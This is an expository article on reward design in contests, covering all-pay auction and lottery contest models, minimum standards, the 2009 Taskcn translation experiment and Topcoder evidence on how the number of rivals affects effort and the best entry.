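# Reward design in contests: crowdsourcing prizes, races to be first and grant competitions

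## What a contest is and how rivals choose their effort

A contest is a competition in which every entrant expends effort but only some receive a reward. Architecture competitions, patent races and applications for research grants are all contests. In *An Introduction to Contests*, Beviá and Corchón (2024) also include struggles that nobody set up as a competition, such as lawsuits, lobbying and wars. As early as 1902, the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide the prize money between first and second place in a race. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, traces the modern theory to work from the late 1960s onwards on rent-seeking, the economists' word for spending money to win favours from a government. The theory has since been applied to promotions inside companies and, with the internet, to open calls in which a company posts a task and pays for the answer it likes best.

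Vojnović's *Contest Theory* (2017) defines a contest by two features. Effort is costly and irreversible, so losers can't recover what they put in. The prize depends on relative performance, so even a superb entry earns nothing if someone else submits a slightly better one. The sponsor sets the rules and pays the reward, and is usually called the funder when the reward is a grant.

### Why not simply hire someone?

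Most work gets done without contests. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) explain when an employer might use one. If effort is easy to monitor, the employer can pay a wage for it. If effort is hidden but output is easy to count, the employer can pay by the piece, as firms do with salespeople. If output is also hard to measure but it is fairly easy to tell which of two people did better, it can make sense to pay by rank; their example is corporate executives. In their model, piece rates and rank prizes produce the same effort if nobody minds risk, so the choice between them depends on whether output or rank is cheaper to measure.

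Research is also difficult to contract for. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) considers a sponsor who cannot see how hard researchers work and could not prove in court whether their results were any good. A laboratory paid in advance can slack off, while one promised payment for a "good" result has to worry that the sponsor will call the result bad and keep the money. A fixed prize avoids both problems. The sponsor owes the same sum whoever wins, so it gains nothing by understating the quality of the winning entry, and a court can easily check whether it paid. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) examines a similar problem and finds that the sponsor often does best to invite just two suppliers, let them innovate, and then have each bid the prize it wants.

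The other common reason for a contest is that the sponsor does not know who can do the work well. A contest lets the sponsor choose after the work is done, rather than before, as in hiring. Netflix, for example, offered a million dollars to any team that could beat its film-recommendation algorithm by 10 per cent. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Sivan, 2014) mentions that the Indian government chose the rupee symbol through a contest. The US Federal Acquisition Institute's *Prize Competitions* tells government buyers that prizes are good at attracting individuals, small firms and contractors who do not normally work for the state, but do not suit routine services or requirements that everybody already understands. That seems right, because if the sponsor already knows what it wants and who can make it, a contest has several people do the same job and pays only one of them.

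### When the highest effort always wins

The simplest model of how much effort contestants make is the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins and no one, winner or not, gets their effort back. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out all of the model's equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing only their own choice.

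Suppose n equally able rivals compete for a prize worth 1, which goes to whoever makes the most effort. Each chooses an effort x, at a cost of x, without seeing what the others choose. No set of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. With two rivals, for example, if one plans to spend 0.40, the other does best to spend 0.41 and win the prize. The first would then rather spend 0.42, and so on. When the leader's effort is close to 1, outbidding is no longer worthwhile, and the other rival prefers to spend nothing. The leader could then win with only 0.01 and would cut back, so the outbidding would start again.

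What can be stable is unpredictability. Let every contestant draw an effort at random, and write F(x) for the chance that the draw is x or less. Someone who spends x wins if all n − 1 rivals spend less, which happens with probability F(x)^(n−1). The expected gain from spending x is therefore

F(x)^(n−1) − x.

Contestants will mix over a range of efforts only if every effort in the range gives them the same expected gain. Otherwise they would drop the worse ones. The range has to reach down to zero, because someone spending the lowest amount in it always loses and might as well lose for free. Zero effort gains zero. So every other effort in the range must gain zero as well, which means F(x)^(n−1) = x, and hence

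F(x) = x^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and 1.

With two rivals, F(x) = x, so every effort from zero to the full value of the prize is equally likely. With three, F(x) is the square root of x. As n grows, efforts concentrate near zero. In a contest of ten, each entrant has a 60 per cent chance of spending less than a hundredth of the prize and about a 7 per cent chance of spending more than half of it. This can be a fair description even if nobody chooses at random, as long as the rivals cannot predict one another.

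Each contestant's expected gain is zero. Together they win a prize worth 1, so their combined effort must also be worth 1 on average, or 1/n each. But with two rivals, combined effort exceeds the value of the prize half the time.

The best entry takes one more step. The highest effort is below x only if all n efforts are, and the probability of that is F(x)^n = x^(n/(n−1)). The expected value of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 is 1 minus the area under its distribution curve, and the area under this one is (n−1)/(2n−1). So the expected best entry is

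1 − (n−1)/(2n−1) = n/(2n−1).

The expected best effort is 2/3 of the prize's value with two rivals, 3/5 with three and about 0.53 with ten, and it falls towards 1/2 as the field grows. In a very large field, the best effort is about equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full value of the prize. Even with a thousand entrants, there is about a one in ten chance that the best effort is worth less than a tenth of the prize.

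If the sponsor could see effort, it could pay one contestant 1 and get 1 unit of effort, all in a single piece of work. Compared with this, a contest wastes between a third and a half of what the sponsor pays for. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) proves that even when contestants differ in ability and each knows only their own, the best entry contains on average at least half of everyone's effort, however many people enter. The paper compares the contest with an ordinary tender, where firms compete with promises and only the winner does any work, so the sponsor gets the full amount from the winner. But a tender works only if the sponsor can hold the winner to the promise. Taylor's sponsor cannot, and may lose up to half the quality by running a contest instead.

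The model also implies that adding rivals makes the best entry worse. This result depends on there being no luck in the work, so that the same effort always yields the same quality. With luck, many independent attempts may turn up something exceptional, an effect known as parallel search. Data from the programming site Topcoder give some idea of which effect is stronger.

The solution above is the only equilibrium with two rivals, but with three or more, Baye and colleagues found a continuum of others in which equally able contestants behave differently. In the most lopsided case with three rivals, two compete as if they were the only contestants and the third never enters. In every one of these equilibria, the contestants' expected gain is zero and their total effort averages 1. The best entry averages 2/3 if the third rival stays out and 3/5 if all three use the same strategy. The theory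 therefore predicts total effort better than it predicts the quality of the winning entry, which is usually what the sponsor of an open call is paying for.

### When effort buys only a better chance

The contestant who puts in the most effort doesn't always win, because judges make mistakes and good work sometimes goes wrong for reasons nobody controls. The standard way to model this is the lottery contest, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, as if each unit of effort were one ticket in a draw.

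If a contestant spends x and the rivals together spend Y, the expected gain is x/(x + Y) − x, again for a prize of 1. A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate Y/(x + Y)² and costs 1 per unit, so the contestant stops where the two are equal. When all n contestants spend the same amount, Y is (n−1)x and the condition becomes (n−1)/(n²x) = 1. Each therefore spends

x = (n−1)/n².

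Fixed efforts are stable this time, and Corchón shows that this equilibrium is the only one.

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each spends 25, wins half the time, and keeps 25 on average after costs. Neither would gain by changing its spending alone. Going up to 36 would raise its chance of winning to 59 per cent and leave 23 on average, while cutting back to 16 would lower the chance to 39 per cent and also leave 23. With ten rivals, each spends 9, for a total of 90, and can expect to come out ahead by 1.

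| Rivals (prize of 100) | All-pay auction: average effort each | All-pay auction: total effort | All-pay auction: best entry | Lottery contest: effort each (also the best entry) | Lottery contest: total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 67 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 33 | 100 | 60 | 22 | 67 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 99 |

With two rivals, adding chance halves effort, because slightly more effort can turn a certain loss into a certain win in an all-pay auction but only slightly improves the odds in a lottery contest. With ten rivals, average effort falls only from 10 to 9, but the best entry falls from 53 to 9 because no contestant has a reason to go far beyond the rest. Vojnović gives the general result that the best entry in a lottery contest can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the total. Sloppy judging may therefore do little harm to a sponsor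 who wants a lot of work from many people, but it does serious harm to one who wants a single excellent entry.

Real contests fall between the lottery contest and the all-pay auction, or outside that range. Economists model this by raising each contestant's effort to a power ε before calculating the shares that set their chances of winning. At ε = 0 the outcome is pure luck, at ε = 1 the model is the lottery contest, and as ε grows without limit it becomes the all-pay auction. For values of ε up to 1, Corchón shows that each of n contestants spends ε(n−1)/n² of the prize, so halving ε halves spending. Two rivals for a prize of 100 would each spend 25 at ε = 1 and 12.5 at ε = 0.5.

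Lazear and Rosen reached the same result with a model in which output is effort plus luck and two workers compete, with the winner paid more than the loser. Each works harder when the gap between the two payments is larger, and less hard when luck varies more, because extra effort is then less likely to decide who wins. An employer who cannot reduce the role of luck can widen the gap instead, and in the model the best gap grows as luck varies more.

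Contestants are better off when chance helps decide the winner. Two equal rivals each expect no net gain in an all-pay auction, but a net gain of a quarter of the prize in a lottery contest.

### What the sponsor is after

Netflix needed only the best algorithm. A company that runs a sales contest among its dealers profits from every sale, including those by dealers who win nothing. An employer deciding whom to promote wants the right person, and values past effort mainly as evidence of who that is. In a patent race, or a search for something that moves, the sponsor may care most about speed.

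These aims conflict, as the table shows. When the number of rivals rises from two to a hundred under the lottery rule, total effort doubles but the best entry falls from 25 to 1. Under the all-pay rule, total effort stays the same and the best entry falls by a quarter. The best design therefore depends on what the sponsor wants.

The bigger difference between contests is in what an entry is. In some, the entry is the product, such as a logo, a program or the predicted structure of a protein. In others it is only an application, and the work that the sponsor wants to support comes later, if at all. The same mathematics can describe both. Olszewski and Siegel (2015), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, use one all-pay model for sales competitions, college admissions and grant competitions, noting that the US National Science Foundation was receiving more than 40,000 applications a year and awarding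 more than 10,000 grants. They then look for the set of prizes that maximizes the contestants' total effort. Using one model is reasonable for describing the contestants, since a grant applicant weighs effort against the chance of success in the same way as a salesperson does.

How much the sponsor values this effort depends on what it produces. Suppose ten rivals spend a total of 90 competing for a prize of 100. A company running a sales contest gets 90 worth of selling, while a research funder gets 90 worth of proposal writing before any research has started. Some of that writing may be valuable, if it improves the research or helps the funder identify strong researchers, which is called screening. The rest is wasted, and a funder should want less of it. Corchón makes a related distinction for society as a whole. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would stop many contests that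 produce nothing, such as the fight over a monopoly right, and might well subsidise those that produce something useful, such as research.

Some reward schemes are only partly contests. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) studies a sponsor who needs an idea and then someone to carry it out, but who cannot observe the research effort or the cost of doing the job. The sponsor's best rule relies mainly on the follow-on contract, with cash as a supplement. It favours the inventor in the competition for that contract if the idea is valuable enough, and handicaps the inventor if it is not.

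A design competition held by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development looks much like this. *Prototypes*, on the website Invest in Results, cites an Urban Institute evaluation which found that the finalist teams put in work worth three to six times the cash prizes they received. If the cash were all they stood to win, neither model could explain this, because no contestant in an equilibrium spends more than the prize is worth. But the department later committed $930 million towards building seven of the winning designs, and the teams were probably competing mainly for that and for reputation. A comparison of effort with prize money in a real contest therefore has to count everything the contestants stood to win.

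### What the models take for granted

Both models assume that the rivals are equally able and that one of them receives the whole reward. Economists have relaxed both assumptions, and results from the crowdsourcing sites Taskcn and Topcoder are relevant to them. Other assumptions are easier to overlook because they concern the setting more than the contestants.

One assumption is that effort is costly and that losers can't recover it. This keeps people from submitting worthless entries. When a software project pays for reports of security flaws and a plausible-looking report takes a minute to generate, that barrier is gone, and the equilibrium above doesn't describe what happens next. Losers may also lose less than the model assumes. A researcher can send a rejected proposal to another funder, and a programmer may enjoy the problem or learn from it, in which case people will put in more effort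 than the prize alone could explain.

In both models judging takes no time or money, and in the all-pay auction it is also perfect. Those assumptions are acceptable for a contest scored by a computer. But when there are 40,000 proposals, people have to read them, usually other researchers, and the contest uses up their time as well as the applicants'.

Contestants also have to believe that the sponsor will pay. This matters more when the sponsor sets a minimum standard and keeps the money if no entry meets it. Vojnović reports that, under fairly general conditions, such a rule draws more total effort than an unconditional prize, and Chawla and colleagues find that it also helps a sponsor who wants the best possible single entry. Netflix could use a minimum standard because anybody can check whether an algorithm is 10 per cent better on a fixed set of data. If a sponsor promises to pay for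 a logo that is "good enough", contestants and the sponsor can disagree about whether an entry qualifies, which is the kind of dispute a fixed prize was supposed to prevent.

Finally, rivals choose their efforts separately, and one contestant's work affects another only by beating theirs. Lazear and Rosen state that their contestants neither communicate nor collude. But Corchón lists sabotage among the things that rivals may spend their resources on, and a contestant who can spoil a competitor's entry more easily than improve their own has good reason to do so. Contestants can also copy from each other, join forces, or hold back results that would help everyone, and the temptation to do so depends a good deal on what the sponsor lets them see.

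## Taskcn: one prize for the best answer

On Taskcn, a Chinese website founded in 2006, anyone who needed a small job done could post a description, a reward and a closing date. Other users sent in finished work, such as a logo, a slogan, a translation or a piece of code. The requester picked a winner, who received 80 per cent of the reward, and the site kept the rest as its fee. Yang, Adamic and Ackerman, in *Crowdsourcing and Knowledge Sharing*, count more than ten Chinese "witkey" sites that opened within two years and worked the same way. Some tasks had several winners, but Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, found that about three quarters had only one.

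Entrants had poor odds of winning. *Individual and Collective User Behavior in Crowdsourcing Services* (DiPalantino, Karagiannis and Vojnovic, 2011) covers about 17,000 tasks over four years, which drew an average of 99 entries each. Translations and business plans drew about 20 each and slogans about 640. Rewards averaged 331 yuan, so after its fee the site paid out less than 3 yuan, or about 40 US cents, per entry. In the site's first eighteen months, according to Yang and colleagues, only 3.2 per cent of the 185,429 people who entered a task ever won one, and 231 people took nearly a fifth of all the wins. But among workers with at least 50 entries, the median earned about 100 yuan a month and the top tenth more than 800, when the average monthly income in China was 2,436 yuan.

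### Effort when ability is private

Contestants on a site like this differ in ability, and each knows only their own. The all-pay auction can allow for this. Suppose n contestants compete for a prize worth 1, which goes to the best entry. Producing an entry of quality q takes effort worth q/v from a contestant of ability v, so someone with ability 0.5 needs twice as much effort as someone with ability 1 to reach the same quality. Each person's ability is drawn independently and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

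Suppose also that everyone follows the same rule, b(v), under which abler people submit better entries. A contestant of ability v could instead submit the entry that the rule prescribes for some other ability z. That entry wins if all n − 1 rivals have abilities below z, which happens with probability z^(n−1), so the expected gain is

z^(n−1) − b(z)/v.

The rule is an equilibrium if nobody gains by imitating someone else's ability, which means that this expression must be largest at z = v. Raising z slightly increases the chance of winning at the rate (n−1)z^(n−2) and the cost at the rate b′(z)/v. Setting the two equal at z = v gives b′(v) = (n−1)v^(n−1). Someone with no ability submits nothing, so b(0) = 0, and therefore

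b(v) = ((n−1)/n) × v^n.

In this model, contestants do not have to choose their effort at random. They cannot see one another's ability, so they cannot predict one another's effort, and this prevents the endless outbidding that occurs when everyone's ability is known. Contestants also come out ahead on average. A contestant of ability v wins with probability v^(n−1), spends effort worth (n−1)/n of the expected prize, and keeps the remaining 1/n.

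Against one rival, a contestant of ability 0.9 submits an entry of quality 0.41, and one of ability 0.5 submits an entry of quality 0.13. With ten contestants, those qualities fall to 0.31 and less than 0.001, so the weaker contestant has practically given up. Economists call this fall in effort the discouragement effect.

The average of v^n is 1/(n+1), so the total effort of all n contestants averages (n−1)/(n+1). The contestant with the highest ability v submits the best entry. For that contestant, v^n averages 1/2, so the best entry averages (n−1)/(2n).

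| Rivals | Total effort | Best entry | Best entry as share of total | Best entry with the ideal minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 75% | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 67% | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.450 | 55% | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.495 | 50.5% | 0.495 |

The best entry's share of the total is (n+1)/(2n), which is always more than half. Here the best entry improves as the field grows, because a larger field is more likely to include someone very able.

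The lower limit of one half that Chawla and colleagues proved also holds when ability is not spread evenly, as long as the highest entry wins. The sponsor benefits only from the best entry, so contestants with less than an even chance of being best waste more effort, on average, than they contribute. But effort rises with the chance of winning, so these contestants also submit the smallest entries, and the proof shows that their waste never outweighs what stronger contestants contribute.

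### Minimum standards, and what a contest costs

Chawla and colleagues reach their results by treating a contest as an auction in which contestants bid work to win money, and the losers do the work too. A result in auction theory called revenue equivalence connects contests to ordinary auctions. If bidders' valuations are private and independent, any two auctions that give the object to whoever values it most, and charge nothing to someone who values it at zero, raise the same amount on average.

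In a tender, only the winner has to do the work. Suppose the sponsor offers a fixed fee of 1, two firms bid the quality they would deliver, and the higher bidder has to deliver the quality that the other one bid. A firm of ability v can deliver quality up to v without a loss, so on average the sponsor gets the lower of two abilities, which is 1/3. The contest also produces 1/3 in total, but that is split between a best entry of 1/4 and a second entry of 1/12 that nobody uses. With ten firms, the sponsor gets 0.82 from the tender and 0.45 from the contest.

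Auction theory also explains why a minimum standard helps. The seller of a painting often does better with a reserve price, even though the painting sometimes goes unsold, because a bidder who would have won cheaply has to pay more. In a contest for the best entry, the sponsor should work out what it gains and loses by letting a contestant of ability v win. For abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the balance is

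v^n − (1 − v^n)/n.

The first term is the highest quality the contestant would produce if sure of winning, multiplied by the chance of being the best. The second is the extra profit that abler contestants keep when a weaker entry is also allowed to win, because they could match its quality with less effort. The sponsor should withhold the prize when the second term is larger, which it can do by rejecting every entry of quality below 1/(n+1).

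With two contestants, the ideal minimum standard is 1/3. In a third of contests nobody meets it, and the sponsor keeps the prize money but gets no entry. Those who do compete each raise the quality of their entry by 1/6, and the best entry averages 1/3 instead of 1/4, even when contests with no entry count as zero. With ten contestants, the ideal standard is 1/11 and the average rises only from 0.450 to 0.455. A minimum standard therefore helps mainly when there are few contestants. Taskcn didn't filter out bad entries, but with a hundred entries per task, the model suggests a filter would have added little.

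Chawla and colleagues compare the contest with the best possible tender, which can also set a minimum standard. With the right standard, a contest gives the sponsor at least half as much quality as that tender for a broad class of ability distributions, including the uniform distribution and the bell curve, and at least a quarter for any distribution. Setting the right standard requires knowing how ability is distributed. A sponsor who doesn't know this and simply rewards the best entry still gets, within the same class, at least (n−1)/(2n) of the best tender's quality with n contestants, or 45 per cent with ten. Chawla and colleagues also prove that, when only the best entry matters, one prize does better than any fixed division among the top places.

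The tender does better in these comparisons only if the sponsor can make the winner deliver what it promised, which seems very unlikely when the sponsor is buying a translation from a stranger for 100 yuan.

They also leave out the losers' costs. Cavallo and Jain (2012), in *Efficient Crowdsourcing Contests*, count everyone's costs and conclude that simultaneous attempts at the same job are wasteful unless quality is uncertain and a deadline is close. Otherwise the sponsor should order one attempt at a time and stop when the latest is good enough. In one version of their model, each attempt costs 1 and its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and V, the value of a perfect answer. The m-th simultaneous attempt then adds V/(m(m+1)) to the expected best, so it is worthwhile only if V is at least m(m+1). If a perfect answer is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt, nine people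 should try.

The average design task on Taskcn drew 49 entries, which by the same formula would be efficient only if a perfect design were worth 2,450 times the cost of producing one entry. That seems unlikely, since requesters offered a median of 240 yuan for designs. It is more plausible for slogans, which take a few minutes to write. Cavallo and Jain's efficient scheme pays everyone who does any work, so the sponsor loses the main attraction of a contest.

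### Does a bigger reward bring more entries?

Taskcn's users also had to choose which contests to enter. DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009) modelled this choice in *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*. In their model, contestants who know only their own ability choose among many tasks with different rewards and then compete. They found that participation rises with the logarithm of the reward, so each doubling of the reward adds about the same number of entrants.

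This is because the chance of winning an all-pay contest falls quickly as rivals are added. A contestant of ability 0.9 beats n − 1 rivals with probability 0.9^(n−1), so each additional rival cuts the chance by a tenth. Six or seven more rivals halve it, which cancels a doubling of the reward, whether from 100 to 200 yuan or from 1,000 to 2,000. If requesters drew the winner at random instead, doubling the reward would attract about twice as many entrants.

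DiPalantino and Vojnovic found that the model fitted data from Taskcn better the more they restricted the data to experienced users. That makes sense, because newcomers had little idea of their chances, and a third of all participants made three or fewer entries and then stopped. In the larger data set, DiPalantino and colleagues again found that entries rose with the reward at a diminishing rate. They also found that workers kept to a narrow range of rewards. Half of them sent more than 40 per cent of their entries to a single range, as one would expect if people of similar skill ended up competing for similar prizes.

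None of this shows what would happen if a requester raised the reward for a given job, because harder jobs usually paid more. Yang and colleagues asked two professional designers to rate the skill required for 157 design tasks without seeing the rewards, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the ratings and the rewards. A task with a large reward might attract few entries because few people could do it. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of difficulty, researchers had to set the rewards at random.

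### The experiment of June 2009

Between 3 and 22 June 2009, Liu and colleagues posted 148 tasks of their own on Taskcn, eight a day, each open for a week and each from a new account. Of these, 120 asked for an English translation of a Chinese graduate student's personal statement or a company's description of itself. The other 28 were small programming jobs in JavaScript or Perl, such as a form that rates the strength of a password as the user types it. The researchers chose work whose quality is fairly objective, so that luck would matter little.

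Half of the tasks paid 100 yuan, the median on the site for both kinds of work, and half paid 300. Only about a tenth of such tasks on the site paid more than 300. In two thirds of the translation tasks, the researchers also posed as a contestant and submitted an excellent translation soon after the task opened. According to Tsinghua SEM's *重金必有勇士，榜样未必激励* (2014), a Chinese-language summary from the business school where Liu taught, they submitted it an hour after the task opened. A bilingual student had written the translation and a native English speaker had revised it. Half of these translations came from an account with no record and half from one that had already won 400 yuan on the site. The researchers never gave the prize to their own entry.

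The tasks drew 3,671 translations from 949 people and 134 programs from 82 people. Graduate students at the University of Michigan, who did not know the purpose of the study, graded the entries on a scale from 1 to 7. About 85 per cent of the translations were invalid because they came from a machine translator or copied an earlier entry. That left 533 valid translations, or between four and five per task.

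| Average entries per task | 100 yuan | 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, no planted answer: all entries | 27 | 35 |
| Translation, no planted answer: valid entries | 4 | 6 |
| Translation, planted answer: all entries | 25 | 35 |
| Translation, planted answer: valid entries | 3 | 6 |
| Programming: all entries | 4 | 6 |
| Programming: valid entries | 3 | 5 |

Tripling the reward increased the number of entries, but by much less than three times. After adjusting for the difficulty of the text and the day of posting, Liu and colleagues estimate that a translation task with the higher reward received ten more entries, of which three were valid. This fits poorly with their initial single-contest model. In that model, if the number of potential contestants is fixed and there is no minimum standard, everyone with any ability enters whatever the reward, and a larger reward only makes them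 work harder. The result fits better with DiPalantino and Vojnovic's model, in which users can move to contests with larger rewards. Because the experiment used only two sizes of reward, it cannot show whether the increase is logarithmic.

Quality also improved modestly. Valid translations scored 0.33 points higher on average at 300 yuan. The best entry in each task scored 0.29 points higher, but this difference is only marginally significant. The programs were slightly better too, but with 28 tasks the difference could easily be due to chance.

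The higher reward seems to have improved the translations by attracting better translators, without making any of them try harder. When Liu and colleagues compared translations by the same person, those for the higher reward were no better than those for the lower one. Average entrant quality, estimated from all the work each person submitted, was higher in the 300-yuan tasks. In the all-pay model, by contrast, a larger prize makes every contestant work harder. The same-person comparison relies on the 43 per cent of valid entrants who took part more than once, so it might miss a small effect.

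### The strong answer that drove away able users

The planted translation was supposed to work like a minimum standard, since anyone could read it and a contestant would have to beat it to win. Suppose the best answer so far has quality q and the prize is worth 1. Beating that answer takes effort worth slightly more than q/v, which is worthwhile only for someone whose ability v is greater than q. Weak contestants should therefore drop out and strong ones stay.

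The planted answer had no detectable effect on the total number of entries, but it reduced the number of valid entries by a little over one per task. It also lowered the average quality of valid entries by 0.62 points and the quality of the best entry by 0.53. This loss in quality was larger than the requester's gain from tripling the reward. The planter's record on the site made no difference.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in quality to able users avoiding these tasks. In a draft of the study, also called *Crowdsourcing with All-pay Auctions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2012) described the avoidance as "unpredicted by theory". Their model covers a single contest, so contestants can't leave it for another. Taskcn had dozens or even hundreds of other open tasks, so a good translator who saw a good translation could choose another task. People who pasted the text into a machine translator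 had no reason to go elsewhere, since their entries took almost no effort.

A requester's minimum standard removes weak competitors and so improves the chances of anyone who meets it, whereas a strong early answer adds a competitor. The planted translations were about as good as the entries that eventually won in the experiment (4.36 against 4.33 on the graders' scale), so a visitor could reasonably think that the contest was practically decided. The experiment therefore provides little evidence against the kind of standard that Chawla and colleagues recommend, which a requester would announce in advance.

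There is reasonably good but not conclusive evidence that able people stayed away from tasks with a planted answer. The average entrant in those tasks was about half a point worse, judged by all their work in the experiment. The evidence from past winnings is weaker. Entrants in 300-yuan tasks had won less before if there was a planted answer, but the difference is only marginally significant and disappears under other definitions of experience, and there was no comparable difference in the 100-yuan tasks. Only 42 of the 949 translators had won at least 100 yuan on the site before the experiment.

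Avoidance probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. In the same-person comparison, a translator's work was 0.61 points worse in tasks with a planted answer, nearly the same as the overall gap of 0.62. If the gap came entirely from able translators avoiding these tasks, it should have shrunk towards zero in this comparison, as the effect of the reward did. Some of those who still took part evidently made less effort, as they would if they were discouraged.

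### Visible answers and small jobs

A requester who wants to attract good people should hide the early entries, and Liu and colleagues suggest hiding contestants' records too. Yang and colleagues say other users could not see Taskcn's entries until the deadline, but Liu and colleagues, who ran an experiment by posting their own tasks there, report that anyone could read an entry unless its author protected it. From August 2008 the site sold protection, at prices from 90 yuan for three months to 300 yuan for a year. Users could also encrypt a file for free and email the password to the requester. In the experiment, contestants protected 53 per cent of the programs but only 8 per cent of the translations.

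The winner-take-all equilibrium assumes that nobody sees anyone else's work. When entries are open, later contestants can use an early good one, so it is safest for an able contestant to wait. Worthless translations were slightly better in tasks with a planted answer, probably because some people had copied it. Experienced users submitted their translations about 17 hours later than inexperienced ones on texts of similar difficulty, although they may also have spent longer on them. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Jian, Li and Liu that, with up to four contestants and no minimum standard, the best entry is better on average when people submit without seeing other entries than when they submit in turn and see the earlier ones. Publishing only the contestants' scores doesn't let anyone copy an entry.

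The results also come from small jobs. Yang and colleagues point out that tasks on such sites have to be fairly simple because nobody can count on being paid. The experiment covered only translation and short programs, where skill decides most of the outcome. It left out logos, the site's speciality, where a requester may gain a lot from seeing fifty different ideas, so its findings on quality are weakest for that kind of work.

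Larger projects used procurement contracts instead of prizes. *The Dawn of Crowdfarms* (Wang, Papangelis and colleagues, 2022) describes the process on ZBJ and EPWK, two of the largest Chinese crowdsourcing sites, and reports interviews with people at 23 small firms that took on such work. For software, video or industrial design that takes weeks, a firm states its interest, negotiates terms and signs a contract with the client. Work begins only after the client has deposited part of the payment with the site. Firms that aren't chosen don't do the job for nothing, but the client can withhold payment after the work is done, a problem that a fixed prize avoids. One interviewee took on a website with a budget of 100,000 yuan for a client whose requirements kept changing, and received a tenth of the money after the client decided that the work fell short.

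## Topcoder: how many rivals, and how many prizes

Taskcn's data can't show how an extra rival affects the people already competing, because nobody controlled how many people entered a task, and tasks with many entrants differed in other ways from tasks with few. Topcoder, a company founded in 2001 that runs programming contests, divides its contestants into groups whose size depends largely on chance.

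Topcoder earns its money by running contests for corporate clients, with prizes of $450 to $1,300. The useful evidence comes from a sideline, the "algorithm" contests it holds about once a week, with problems that its staff invent and no client needs. These contests keep members interested and give each a public skill rating, calculated from past results much like a chess rating. Coders get 75 minutes for three problems, typically worth 250, 500 and 1,000 points. The points for a problem start to fall as soon as a coder opens it, and a program earns them only if it passes a large set of automatic tests, so there is hardly any judging noise.

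Several hundred people usually take part at once, and Topcoder splits them into "rooms" of at most 20. Every room in a division gets the same problems, but coders compete mainly within their own room, and any cash prizes go to the top finishers in each room. From 2004 the company assigned coders to rooms at random.

The size of a room also depends on luck. Topcoder opens as few rooms as it can without putting more than 20 people in any of them, so 360 coders would fill 18 rooms of 20, while 361 would need 19 rooms of 19. Between 5 and 7 per cent of coders then do not turn up. Coders in a room of 17 face the same problems at the same hour as coders in a room of 20, and nothing about the coders explains the difference in room size. The main weakness of comparing rooms this way is that nearly all of them hold between 15 and 20 people.

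### Why more rivals might help

In much of the theory, sponsors do best with a small field, and in Che and Gale's model the best number of suppliers is often two. These results rest on the discouragement effect and leave out the gains from parallel search. In 2008 Terwiesch and Xu combined the two in a model where an entry's quality depends on the contestant's expertise, effort and luck.

A simple case with equally expert contestants shows how the two forces compare. Suppose that effort x adds θ ln x to the quality of an entry, and that luck adds a random amount with spread μ, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the good side. The result is a lottery contest with each effort raised to the power ε = θ/μ, so for ε up to 1 each of n contestants spends ε(n−1)/n² of the prize. The best of n Gumbel draws beats a single draw by μ ln n on average. Apart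 from a constant, the expected quality of the best entry is therefore

θ ln((n−1)/n²) + μ ln n.

The θ term is the discouragement effect and the μ term is the parallel search effect. If θ is half of μ, going from two contestants to 20 cuts each person's effort by about four fifths, which lowers quality by 0.83μ. The extra draws add 2.30μ, so the expected best entry improves by 1.47μ. Whenever μ is at least θ, each additional contestant improves the expected best entry.

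Terwiesch and Xu concluded that when solvers differ in expertise, each one cuts effort as more people enter, so a restricted field is sometimes better. Körpeoğlu and Cho (2018), in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, corrected mistakes in this theory and found that some highly expert solvers may work harder when the field grows, because more entrants raise the best performance they have to beat. An open contest is therefore the best choice more often than Terwiesch and Xu thought.

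The all-pay model with private ability has the same feature. With n contestants, the equilibrium entry of a contestant of ability v is ((n−1)/n) × v^n, so adding one more contestant raises the entries of everyone with ability above 1 − 1/n². That threshold is 0.75 when a third contestant joins two, and 0.99 when an eleventh joins ten.

### Predictable and unpredictable problems

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 contests from 2001 to 2007, counting each room's work on each problem as one contest. They compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for competitors' ratings, which matters because competitors were not yet randomly assigned to rooms in the early years.

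The average score was 283, and each extra rival in a room lowered the room's average by about 4.6 points. Going from 15 coders to 20 would lower it by about 8 per cent. The drop was about the same in contests without cash prizes. It was larger among high scores, at 9.4 points for the 90th percentile against 1.7 for the median. But the best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points per rival, too little to distinguish from zero, because the benefit of another coder attempting the problem roughly offset the discouragement from added competition.

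The balance depended on the problem. Topcoder's designers tag each problem with one or more of 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or graph theory, and about half of the problems have a single tag. Single-tag problems usually have a standard solution method. In one, coders had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length from the edge of a table, and 82 per cent of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems with several tags tend to need a new approach. A basketball problem that mixed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics attracted 338 coders, of whom 66 submitted a program and 47 got it right.

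| Change in score for each extra rival | Single-area problems | Problems with several areas |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −5.5 | +2.2 |

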